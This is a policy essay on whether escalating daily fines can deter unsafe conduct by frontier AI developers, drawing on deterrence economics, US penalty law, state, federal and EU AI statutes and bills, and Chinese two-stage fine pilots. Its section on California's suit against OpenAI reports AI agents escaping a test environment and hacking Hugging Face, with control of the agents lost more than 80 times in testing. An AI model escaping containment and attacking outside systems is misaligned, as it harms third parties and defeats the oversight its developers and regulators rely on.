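# Whether escalating daily fines can deter unsafe conduct by frontier AI developers

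## How an escalating daily fine works and when it deters

A daily fine is a penalty that accrues separately for each day a violation continues, so a factory that runs without a permit for thirty days owes thirty penalties. An escalating daily fine rises as the violation goes on or when the violator breaks the rule again. US environmental law has relied on daily fines for decades, and several US bills would now apply them to the companies that build the most capable AI models. A rich company can pay a single fine and carry on, but the hope is that it will find a growing fine harder to ignore. Whether it does depends on fairly simple arithmetic, but several of the quantities involved are hard to estimate.

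Other legal tools serve related purposes. A one-time fine punishes a past act, and nothing the violator does afterwards changes the amount. Damages go to the people a violation has hurt, and the amount depends on their loss. A court order requires someone to do something or to stop, but disobeying it carries no penalty until a court or a statute sets one, often a daily fine.

In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished daily fines from one-time fines. A Virginia judge had told a miners' union that it would pay $100,000 for every future violent breach of a strike injunction and $20,000 for every nonviolent one, and the total passed $64 million. The justices accepted that a fine for each day of disobedience exerts "a constant coercive pressure", because the charges stop once the violator obeys. But each of the union's fines was for a completed act, and the union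 could not avoid it by obeying later. The Court therefore treated the fines as criminal punishment, which required a jury trial, even though the judge had announced them in advance.

Unlike damages, civil penalties go to the government. In *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a penalty can still benefit a polluter's neighbours if it makes the polluter stop and keeps it from starting again. The polluter, a company that had discharged too much mercury into a river, had argued that its neighbours gained nothing because the money did not go to them. The Court added that a threat deters only if it is credible.

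### Three ways the bill can grow

In the simplest kind of daily fine, the amount is the same for each day of a violation, so the total grows but the daily rate does not escalate. For example, a US statute on chemical emergencies lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order a facility to take part in local emergency planning, and a facility that disobeys owes up to $25,000 per day (EPA, 2022). Inflation adjustments have since raised that maximum to $71,545 (eCFR, *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation*), so 100 days of disobedience could cost about $7.2 million. These daily figures are the most the law allows per violation, and the sum a violator actually pays may be far lower.

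In the same statute, Congress set a higher cap for repeat offences. A company that fails to report a chemical release faces a penalty of up to $25,000 a day for a first violation and up to $75,000 a day for any later one, or $71,545 and $214,637 after adjustment for inflation. The higher cap depends on past violations rather than on how long the current one lasts, so a first violation that continues for a year stays under the lower cap if the regulator counts the whole year as one violation.

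A rate that rises with time is more unusual. In early 2023, Twitter missed a deadline to hand over records under a search warrant. A federal judge told the company that further delay would cost $50,000 for the first day, with the daily fine doubling each day after that. The total reached $350,000 after three days ($50,000, $100,000 and $200,000). After 31 days it would have been about $107 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world. The D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, upheld the order on narrow grounds, because Twitter had never objected to the formula and $350,000 was not unreasonable for a company worth $40 billion. The judges said that a schedule of this kind would generally be improper without a cap on the daily amount.

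Congress set a milder escalating penalty for dumping sewage sludge at sea, charged by the ton and raised yearly rather than daily. The U.S. Code's *Ocean dumping of sewage sludge and industrial waste* section set a penalty of $600 for each dry ton that a city with a phase-out agreement dumped in 1992, and the rate rose by 11% in 1993, 12% in 1994 and so on. The real cost rose faster than the rate, because a city paid 90% of the 1992 penalty into its own trust account, to spend on a replacement for dumping, and that share fell by five points a year. The rest was $60 a ton in 1992 and would have been about $100 in 1993. Probably nobody ever paid the 1993 rate. According to EPA's *Reilly in New York to Mark End of Sewage Sludge Dumping*, the six New Jersey authorities had stopped by March 1991, and New York City's court-ordered schedule let it dump only until June 1992.

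### The condition for deterrence

Breaking a rule pays when the gain is larger than the penalty the violator can expect. For a daily fine, that means a violation pays when

G > p × s × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_D)

Here G is the total gain from the violation, p is the chance that the regulator detects it, and s is the share of the fine that survives court and settlement. The bracketed terms are the daily fines, summed over the D days that count. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

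The underlying idea comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker 1974). Becker argued that a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources for other activities. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

Suppose a company gains $2 million a day by skipping a safety requirement and does so for 100 days, for a total of $200 million. At $1 million a day, the nominal fine is $100 million. If the regulator has a 50% chance of finding the violation and settlement reduces the fine to 10% of its original amount, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $5 million. The company's expected net gain is $195 million.

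This result does not depend on how long the violation lasts. Each extra day brings $2 million of gain and $50,000 of expected penalty, so a flat fine that does not deter the company on day 1 will not deter it on day 1,000. The fine would have to be $40 million a day for the company to break even. Even with perfect detection and full collection, the $1 million fine would not deter the company, because it is half of what the company makes each day.

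A rising rate does change the comparison. Let the fine start at $1 million and go up by $1 million every day. Over 100 days the paper total is $5.05 billion, and the expected penalty is about $252 million, which is more than the gain. But a company that can do this sum will not stay for 100 days. It will stop around day 40, when one more day adds as much expected penalty as profit, and it will keep about $39 million. So this schedule shortens the violation without preventing it. (The sum assumes that the chance of detection is 50% however long the violation lasts. If 50% is right for 100 days and shorter violations are harder to find, the company would keep even more.)

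The condition also affects how to read evidence about fines. *Does Environmental Deterrence Work?* (Silberman, 2000), written by an EPA attorney, gives the example of a regulator that raises penalties from $100 to $1,000 for firms that consider anything below $2,000 trivial. The firms don't change their conduct, and an analyst might conclude that fines do not work, when the fines are still too small. In the case above, a tenfold increase to $10 million a day would leave the company $150 million ahead and its conduct unchanged.

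The share of a fine that remains after settlement is easy to overlook because no statute states it. In the mercury case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a state regulator had earlier settled with Laidlaw for far less than the company had gained by violating its permit. Laidlaw had prompted the state's lawsuit, paid the filing fee and drafted the complaint.

The version of the model in *Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on the enforcement of laws and business regulations, assumes that potential offenders are rational and know the enforcement regime fully. The formula also treats doubling the chance of detection as equivalent to doubling the fine, whereas Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance matters more. Delay weakens a fine too, since at a 10% discount rate, a fine that a company pays five years late costs it only about 62% of its face value.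 Silberman points out that for many firms a falling share price or bad publicity may hurt far more than the penalty, and those losses should be subtracted from G.

A penalty formula can be based on either the harm a violation causes or the violator's gain. *Optimal Civil Penalties* (Nash 1986), a working paper by an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes the standard economic approach, which sets the penalty at the harm done divided by the chance of detection. Firms then still violate whenever their gain exceeds the harm, which economists count as efficient. EPA penalties are instead supposed to take back the violator's gain and add a further amount. The gain is the more useful basis for a drafter who wants a safety rule obeyed and cannot put a figure on the harm from an unsafe AI model.

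### Starting a violation and continuing one

The analysis so far assumes that a company makes one decision, in advance. Real companies make at least two, first whether to start violating the rules and then, if the regulator catches them, whether to continue. A fine can strongly deter one of these choices and do almost nothing to deter the other.

When a company decides whether to start a violation, detection is uncertain, so p lowers the expected penalty. Once the regulator has found the violation, p no longer matters for that violation. The fines for past days no longer matter much either, because the company owes them whether or not it stops. The company now compares tomorrow's gain with the part of tomorrow's fine that it expects to pay. In the $2 million case, the flat $1 million fine is still too small, so the company continues even though the regulator knows. Under Twitter's doubling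 schedule, the daily fine passes $2 million on day 7. Even if the company expects to pay only a tenth of it after settlement, the expected cost of another day passes $2 million on day 10.

Twitter complied within days, but this is weak evidence that the escalating schedule worked, because the company had already promised the judge it would comply and later argued that nothing could have made it move faster.

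If the count of days begins only when the regulator finds a violation, a company can break the rule, stop as soon as the regulator does so, and owe nothing. The fine then strongly deters the company from continuing the violation but not from starting it. Counting from the first day of the violation can also deter starting, but the effect depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be caught.

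Economists have defended light penalties for first violations, an argument that *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) traces to work by Harrington in 1988. A regulator that finds fines costly to impose can underpenalize one-time violations and save its harshest treatment for repeated ones. Plants get a chance to fix the problem, and the threat of harsher treatment is their main incentive to do so. This approach is sensible where a first violation is usually a stuck valve or a late report, but it is a poor fit where the first violation may be the one that does the damage.

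Whether a penalty should rise over time depends on how companies decide. Nash distinguishes violations that a firm begins once and continues until someone catches it from violations that it reconsiders each period. For the first kind, a fixed penalty works as well as one that varies with the violation's length. For the second, a varying penalty is better in theory, but it should fall over time if detection gets easier. In Nash's example, the harm is $100 a year and the chances of detection in successive years are 20%, 25% and 100%, so the penalties are $500, $400 and $100. Nash rejects this as policy, partly because violators would argue that they had been cheating for longer than the regulator claimed. The example still shows that escalation needs a justification other than the chance of detection. A better one concerns the company's decision to continue after the regulator has found a violation,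 when detection is no longer in question and only the size of the next day's fine matters.

Even then, a regulator has to check that the company has stopped. Nash found that violations in FTC cases against companies that broke existing orders had lasted an average of 3.1 years before detection, and thought the true average was closer to 3.6 years.

Lawyers also distinguish specific deterrence, a fine's effect on the company that pays it, from general deterrence, its effect on others who see it. EPA needs general deterrence because it cannot be everywhere. Silberman counts about 168,000 federal and state inspections in a good year for nearly eight million regulated entities, or roughly one for every 48. A well-publicized case can influence many others. In 1999 EPA's New England office invited more than 350 colleges to a compliance workshop, and fewer than 40 people signed up. After it brought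 a penalty action against the University of New Hampshire and wrote to every college president about it, more than 330 requests to attend came in, though this doesn't establish that violations stopped.

### Frontier developers and the steps a designer must get right

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by their computing power and revenue. They are few and rich, and they compete hard. Their racing incentive is the pressure to cut safety work because a rival may get ahead. This pressure raises G. A developer that releases a model before finishing a legally required safety test gains the extra weeks of sales plus the value of its lead over a rival, which may be much larger and is much harder to estimate. It may also gain that lead on the day of release, in which case a fine that starts low and climbs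 for months would come too late to deter the release.

Racing between developers can also make the fine more effective. Developers cut corners partly because they fear that others are doing so. If every developer believes that its rivals will pay heavily for the same violation, that fear shrinks, and so does G. EPA pursues something similar when it takes back the gains from noncompliance to "level the playing field". With so few developers, each could watch closely what happens to the others, which could strengthen or weaken deterrence. If one developer absorbs a fine and carries on, the rest learn that they can do the same.

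Anyone drafting an escalating daily fine has to start from what existing AI laws and bills provide. The drafter then has to decide which conduct counts as a continuing violation and on which day the count begins. The drafter also has to work out how the regulator will find violations and whether developers will believe that it will act on them. The next decisions are how large the daily amount must be relative to what the violation is worth, how steeply it should rise, and where it should stop. The schedule then has to hold up in court, and enough of it has to remain after the negotiation that follows. After that, the drafter can look at how large technology companies have reacted to recurring fines and test the complete schedule on a realistic example of a developer before relying on it.

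## What AI laws and bills now say about daily fines

The clearest daily fines for frontier developers are still in bills. California and New York have enacted laws that set fines per violation and do not mention days, and the European Union caps its fines at a percentage of a company's turnover. Several bills in the 119th Congress would impose daily fines, but Congress has passed none of them. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

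### State and European laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

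*California § 22757.15* (2025), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, fines a large developer up to $1 million "per violation" if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on the violation's severity. Only the state attorney general can sue for the fine, and the section gives the developer no time to fix the problem first. The fine doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, so one that hides an incident breaks the law but owes nothing under this section.

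For the smallest company that can owe this fine, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists many changes that lawmakers made to answer opponents, including a cut in the fine from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Lawmakers also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. These changes lowered two parts of the deterrence condition, the fine and the chance of detection.

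SB 53 replaced a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. For violations that caused or imminently threatened harm, SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations. That cap would have risen as models became more expensive to train, whereas SB 53's stays at $1 million until lawmakers change it.

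New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for any later one. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, but lawmakers cut both tenfold in the final deal with Governor Kathy Hochul. Like the federal cap on fines for unreported chemical releases, RAISE's maximum rises for repeat violations but doesn't increase the longer a violation lasts.

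Illinois enacted its own law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California dropped that requirement, which affects whether anyone finds violations that developers don't report.

The EU's AI Act sets by far the highest maximum fine of the laws already passed. Since August 2026, Article 101 has allowed the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, 600 times the most that California can collect for one violation.

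It is less clear whether the Commission can also impose daily fines. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the European term for a recurring fine meant to force compliance with an order, in its passage on what the Commission must weigh when setting an amount. But the article has no rate or ceiling for such a payment and no rule on when the Commission may impose one. The EU's laws on large online platforms include all of these, so the AI Act is probably not a working example of a daily fine for drafters to follow. The Commission must still consider how long a violation lasted, along with its nature and gravity.

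### Bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9925. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, and its five original cosponsors include Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

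The bill has three tiers of developers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Large developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, have to retain a government-licensed organization that judges whether their safety measures are adequate.

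Most of these duties carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The fine can accrue daily because "each day during which a violation continues constitutes a separate violation." The US attorney general can sue to collect, and so can any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the federal reports. Neither has to give the developer time to fix the violation first.

What the $1 million a day attaches to deserves a close reading. A large developer has to comply with its own framework, so a breach of a safety promise could run up the fine daily. The duties of very large developers are mostly about access and paperwork. They have to open their records to the verifier, and they have to describe in writing what they will do about its recommendations. A developer that honestly reports that it will not follow a recommendation does not obviously break any of the duties on the list,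 though if the danger is imminent the verifier has to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. (The list also seems to contain a lettering slip. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which a developer cannot violate, and omits the next one, which requires developers to keep records.)

The penalty for failing to register is a fixed $10,000 a day, so a large developer that ran an unregistered model for a year would owe $3.65 million. A government lawyer could argue for the $1 million penalty instead, because it covers any violation of "this section" and the registration duty is in the same section. But courts usually let a specific provision override a general one, which suggests the $10,000 penalty would apply.

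The largest fine, up to $10 million per violation, is for disobeying an emergency order, which is a government order to suspend or restrict a model. Each day counts as a separate violation, and only the US attorney general can sue. Willful disobedience is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. A developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the first order is issued, unless the Secretary decides that the danger leaves no time.

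One continuing breach of an ordinary duty could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, or $100 million over 100 days. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, or $1 billion over 100 days. Neither daily maximum rises as a violation continues, and the higher one applies only if the government issues a new order. A judge could start below these maximums and raise the fine over time, but the bill does not require this.

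Three other bills would impose daily fines. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal testing program before release. Developers that did not would owe at least $1 million a day. A Senate bill on testing by the National Security Agency would set a minimum fine of $100,000 a day. The AI Kill Switch Act would reportedly impose fines of up to $20 million a day.

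| Provision | Status in December 2026 | Amount | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million | Per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Per violation, with a higher cap for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | One fine, with duration as a factor |
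| FRONTIER Act, most duties | Bill | Up to $1 million | Per violation, each day separate |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | Bill | $10,000 | Per day |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Bill | Up to $10 million | Per violation, each day separate |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | At least $1 million | Per day |
| Senate bill on National Security Agency testing | Bill | At least $100,000 | Per day |
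| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Up to $20 million, as reported | Per day |

On paper, the Hawley-Blumenthal fine is stronger than the ordinary FRONTIER Act fine, although both are usually quoted as $1 million a day. The Hawley-Blumenthal figure is a minimum, so a court that finds a violation cannot order less, though the government may still settle for less. The FRONTIER Act figure is a maximum, so a court could legally order $5,000 a day.

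Some proposals would rely on damages as well as fines. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a framework on catastrophic AI risks.

### Whether "per violation" can mean "per day"

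SB 53 does not define a violation, so how much a developer could owe is open to argument. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a cyberattack test on every model before employees use it internally. The company skips the test for two models and lets staff use both for 100 days. On the narrowest reading, it has broken its framework once and owes at most $1 million. If each model counts separately, the maximum is $2 million. If each day also counts separately, the maximum is $200 million.

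The argument for counting each day as a separate violation is that a developer has to comply with its framework all the time, so a company that stays out of compliance for a second day has broken the law again. If days did not count, the fine for ignoring the law for a year would be no larger than the fine for ignoring it for a day.

The case against reading SB 53 as allowing daily fines is stronger. Legislatures that want a daily fine usually write one, as the drafters of the FRONTIER Act did in a single sentence and as Congress did decades ago for chemical emergencies. Courts also tend to read penalty statutes narrowly. Lawmakers had just cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, so they are unlikely to have meant to allow $365 million a year. And a judge can already account for duration under SB 53, because the fine depends on severity and a long violation can be treated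 as more severe, up to the $1 million maximum.

No court appears to have ruled on the question. An attorney general would have a better chance counting violations by model or by broken requirement than by day. Even on the narrow reading, paying $1 million would not permanently exempt a developer, because the state could sue again over conduct that continued after the first judgment. But a new lawsuit takes months or years, and a daily fine would accrue throughout that time.

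The same ambiguity would have larger consequences in New York. If each day were a separate violation, the second day might count as a "later" one and carry the $3 million maximum. The maximum fine for a 100-day breach would then be $298 million, compared with $1 million if the breach were a single violation. A drafter can remove this doubt in two sentences, by stating whether each day is a separate violation and whether a second day is a repeat offense.

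### California's suit against OpenAI

The first large state case over a frontier developer's loss of control rests on general laws rather than SB 53's fines. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and unlawful business practices by any company, and the law on public nuisances. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

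California concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Lawmakers narrowed the incident definitions in the same round of changes that cut the maximum fine. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement for loss of control, so a developer would probably have to report a similar attack within 72 hours or face fines of up to $1 million for each day the report was late. The 72 hours would begin only once the developer had learned enough to believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI claims it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

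California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, an injunction, and the return of money that people and organizations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

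At $2,500 each, it takes 400 violations to reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total will depend almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If each user whom OpenAI misled counted as one violation instead, a million users would mean up to $2.5 billion per defendant. Counting by the day would add little for the attack itself, which lasted about two and a half days. The alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards lasted longer, and the injunction is aimed at those.

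OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

One part of the complaint resembles an SB 53 violation. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, and SB 53 fines a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But an internal policy may not be part of that framework, and a $1 million fine would add little to an injunction and a claim on profits. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state's choice suggests that prosecutors will turn to other laws when the problem is how a company runs its tests and the AI law mainly fines missing documents and reports. It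 does not prove that the AI law is useless.

A weakness of general law is that it has no reporting deadlines or required frameworks, so the state has to extract the facts itself. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A specialized statute can require a developer to hand over such facts before anyone sues, and a daily fine suits that duty because late days are easy to count.

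The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own requirements that AI developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* identifies SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause is aimed at. The bill would not affect generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably still bring a case like the one against OpenAI. If a judge in such a case ordered a developer to publish risk reports, the order could lead to a dispute because the bill reserves similar requirements for the federal government. In exchange for losing their own AI fines, states that opted in could sue for the federal fines of up to $1 million a day.

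## Choosing what to fine by the day and when the count starts

A bill can make each day of a violation a separate offence with one sentence, as the FRONTIER Act does. That sentence does not increase the penalty for a violation that ends within a day, and it does not specify which day counts as the first. If a drafter neglects either point, a large daily fine can apply to very few days.

### Conduct that lasts and conduct that is already over

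A continuing violation is a breach that goes on until the violator acts. A practical test is whether the developer could end the breach tomorrow and whether an outsider could tell that it had. If nothing the developer does can end the breach, a growing fine gives it no reason to act, which was the problem with the miners' union's fines.

An unpublished safety framework passes this test easily. The breach begins the day after the deadline and ends when the document appears on the company's website, where anyone can check. A late incident report is also a continuing breach until the developer files it, but the first day is harder to establish because the evidence of when the developer learned of the incident is in its own messages.

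Refusing an audit is a continuing violation that lasts until the auditor gets access, but a developer that hands over half of the records can argue that it is no longer refusing. The statute could keep counting days until the auditor confirms in writing that it has what it asked for, with a quick appeal for a developer that thinks the auditor is asking for too much. Running a model in breach of an order is also a continuing violation. A regulator can check whether a public model is still running by sending it a query, but it needs the server logs if only the company's staff use the model.

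By contrast, a reckless test that lasts an hour is over by the time a regulator hears of it, so the developer has nothing left to stop and the count is one day. Even the July attack on Hugging Face would count as only three days. The length of a test is also a poor measure of its danger, since an hour with a badly contained model could do more harm than a month of late paperwork.

A release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is over just as quickly. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy them and run the model, so the developer can delete its own page but not the copies. If the daily count stops at the deletion, the developer pays for only a few days even though the release is permanent. If the count continues after that, the developer has no way to end it. Destroying the logs an auditor needs raises the same problem. For this kind of conduct, a drafter needs either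 a one-time fine large enough to deter it or a duty that applies before the act, when an order can still prevent it.

When a breach is not clearly a single event or a continuing one, the wording of the duty decides whether it can be fined by the day. Suppose a law requires a developer to test a model before releasing it. A developer that skips the test has arguably broken the law once, on the day of release. If the law instead forbids a developer to offer a model it has not tested, the breach lasts as long as the model is on offer. Both rules require the same behaviour, but only the second clearly supports a daily fine.

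A drafter can sometimes make daily fines work for a momentary violation in the same way, by fining the condition that made the event possible. If a law requires developers to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, and a developer runs its test environment without isolation for three months, the violation lasts about 90 days even if the accident takes an hour. This works only if a rule prohibits the condition, and the regulator has to prove that the condition lasted the whole time. Regulators may also be tempted to describe every accident as a standing failure, which would make the size of the fine depend mostly on how a lawyer words the complaint.

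| Conduct | First day | What ends it | Can a regulator count days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished safety framework | Day after the deadline | Publication | Yes |
| Late incident report | Day after the reporting deadline | A complete report | Yes, if it can prove when the developer knew |
| Refused audit | Day the developer denies access | Full access for the auditor | Yes |
| Model running in breach of an order | Day the order takes effect | Shutting the model down | Yes |
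| Untested model on offer | Day of release | Withdrawal, or a completed test | Only if the law bans offering it as well as releasing it |
| Reckless test that ends in an hour | Day of the test | Already over | No |
| Release of model weights | Day of release | Nothing | No |
| Destroyed audit logs | Day of destruction | Nothing | No |

### Three possible first days

The US Clean Air Act treats each day of illegal emissions as a separate violation, so the count starts on the first day, even if no one has noticed the breach yet. Hu, Wang and Wu (2024), in *How Transplanted Institutions Diverge*, call this a one-stage daily fine. A drafter could instead start the count when the regulator notifies the company. China uses a two-stage daily fine. An inspector who finds a violation imposes a one-time fine and orders the firm to correct it. The daily fine applies only if a second inspection finds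 the violation still going on.

The start date can greatly change the total fine. Suppose a developer offers an untested model for 90 days before the regulator notifies it of the breach, and withdraws the model ten days later. At $1 million a day, it owes $100 million if the count starts at the first breach and $10 million if it starts at notice. Under the Chinese rule, the daily fine depends on when inspectors return. If they return eight days after notice and find the model still on offer, the developer owes eight days of daily fines on top of its one-time fine. If they return twelve days after notice, the model has been withdrawn and the developer owes no daily fine.

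Of these rules, only counting from the first breach exposes a company to daily fines as soon as it starts a violation. But the regulator then has to prove when the violation began, and the company holds the records. The Clean Air Act eases this burden somewhat. Once the EPA has notified a company and shown that the violation probably continued, the law presumes that it went on every day from the notice until the company proves otherwise. The regulator still has to prove any earlier days.

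Starting the count early can also discourage companies from reporting their own breaches. A developer that discovers a year-old breach faces 365 days of fines if it reports the breach, and perhaps none if it keeps quiet. Drafters can reduce this problem by forgiving part of the fine for companies that report themselves. An early start can also be unfair when a duty is vague. If a statute requires an "adequate" safety framework, a developer might run up a year of fines before any official has said what counts as adequate.

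Starting the count at notice solves the fairness problem, because the regulator can prove the date with a delivery receipt and the company cannot plead ignorance after it. But the daily fine then does not cover the days before notice, which favours a developer that hides its violation well. For duties with a fixed public deadline, the deadline already works as notice. If a company has to publish its framework by January 1, the count can start on January 2 without a separate notice.

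Imposing daily fines only if a firm fails to fix a violation takes the least work for the regulator. Inspectors can establish the start and end of the period with two visits, without reconstructing what happened before the first. They can also concentrate on firms they already know have broken the rules. That mattered in China, where Hu and colleagues report that one Shanghai district had 25 staff to monitor more than 10,000 enterprises.

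### The pilots in Chongqing and Shenzhen

China tried the two-stage fine in Chongqing from 2007 and in Shenzhen from 2010. An inspector who found a plant over its emission limit fined it once and told it that inspectors would return unannounced within 30 days. If the plant was still over the limit, it owed the original fine again for each day between the two visits. The cycle repeated until the plant complied. The daily rate was flat and applied only after a failed second inspection, but the jump from one fine to as many as thirty was steep. Shenzhen capped the rate at 10,000 yuan a day, about $1,500 at the time, while Chongqing's ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

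A one-time fine does not change a firm's odds of inspection, so a firm that found polluting profitable pays the fine and keeps polluting. A guaranteed return visit with a much larger fine makes continuing to pollute less profitable, but only for firms that inspectors have already caught.

To see whether firms behaved this way, Hu and colleagues followed 3,883 manufacturing firms from 2004 to 2013 in the two pilot cities and 18 neighbouring cities and prefectures that still used one-time fines. They compared changes in fined firms after the pilots began with changes in other firms over the same years, which should cancel out national trends. Fined firms in the pilot cities cut their organic water pollution, measured as chemical oxygen demand (COD), by 62.8% and their sulphur dioxide emissions by 29.6%. Firms that paid one-time fines made no significant cut. Neither did firms in the pilot cities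 that inspectors had not yet fined, even though they knew, or could have known, that the new rule applied to them.

Ningxia, a region in western China, wrote a daily fine into its environmental regulation in 2009 but did not impose one until 2015, after the national law had taken effect. To check that firms were not simply reacting to the announcement of a policy, the researchers analyzed Ningxia as if the rule had started in 2010. They found no significant change in the emissions of fined firms. This is also a small piece of evidence that a daily fine does little if nobody imposes it, although the Ningxia sample is much smaller than the main one.

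Large firms cut pollution by buying equipment, and their COD emissions fell by about two thirds while their sales rose by about 24%. Small firms cut it mostly by producing less. Their sales fell by about 42% and their COD emissions by about 43%, so they emitted about as much per yuan of sales as before.

At firms with affiliates outside the area, by contrast, sales at the fined plants fell by about 60%, with no sign of new equipment, and the affiliates sold more and polluted more relative to similar affiliates. The evidence on the affiliates is weaker than the evidence on the fined plants. The increase in their sales is only weakly significant, and in the same estimate sales at affiliates of pilot-city firms fell by about half once the pilots began, whether or not inspectors had fined the firm. Production moving in from the pilot cities cannot explain that fall.

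The results also call for caution because firms reported their own emissions, and a firm expecting another inspection has a motive to underreport. Still, the growth in treatment equipment suggests that much of the improvement was real. Only two cities ran the pilot, so it is hard to rule out that something else happening in both explains the improvement.

The most important point for a drafter seems to be that the study cannot separate the effect of the daily fine from that of the return visit, because firms in the neighbouring cities had neither. Thirty days at Shenzhen's maximum came to 300,000 yuan, or about $45,000, which was not much for a large manufacturer, yet large firms installed expensive equipment. Perhaps the certainty that an inspector would return, with the attention and further trouble that could follow, mattered as much as the money.

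Before the pilot, only 4.8% of violators in Chongqing corrected the problem after a first fine. The rate reached 69% in 2010 and 95.5% by the end of 2014. These figures have no comparison city, so they cannot show how much of the rise came from the new fine. But they fit the main result, which also measures what firms did after inspectors had caught them.

### Would counting from the first day have worked better?

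China never tried a one-stage fine, so Hu and colleagues simulated one. They built a model in which each firm weighs the cost of cleaner equipment against the fines it expects, and fitted it to pre-pilot data on firms in and around the pilot cities. In the model, an inspector has a 4.75% chance of visiting a given firm, and a first fine averages 0.35% of the firm's sales. The daily fine multiplies that amount by 10, 20 or 30 days. The two-stage rule applies the larger fine only at a follow-up visit, which is certain to happen, while the one-stage rule applies it at the first inspection.

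| Rule, with 30 days counted | Firms complying | Change in emissions | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time fine | 47.4% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Two-stage daily fine | 49.0% | −1.8% | −0.04% |
| One-stage daily fine | 54.0% | −7.3% | −0.10% |

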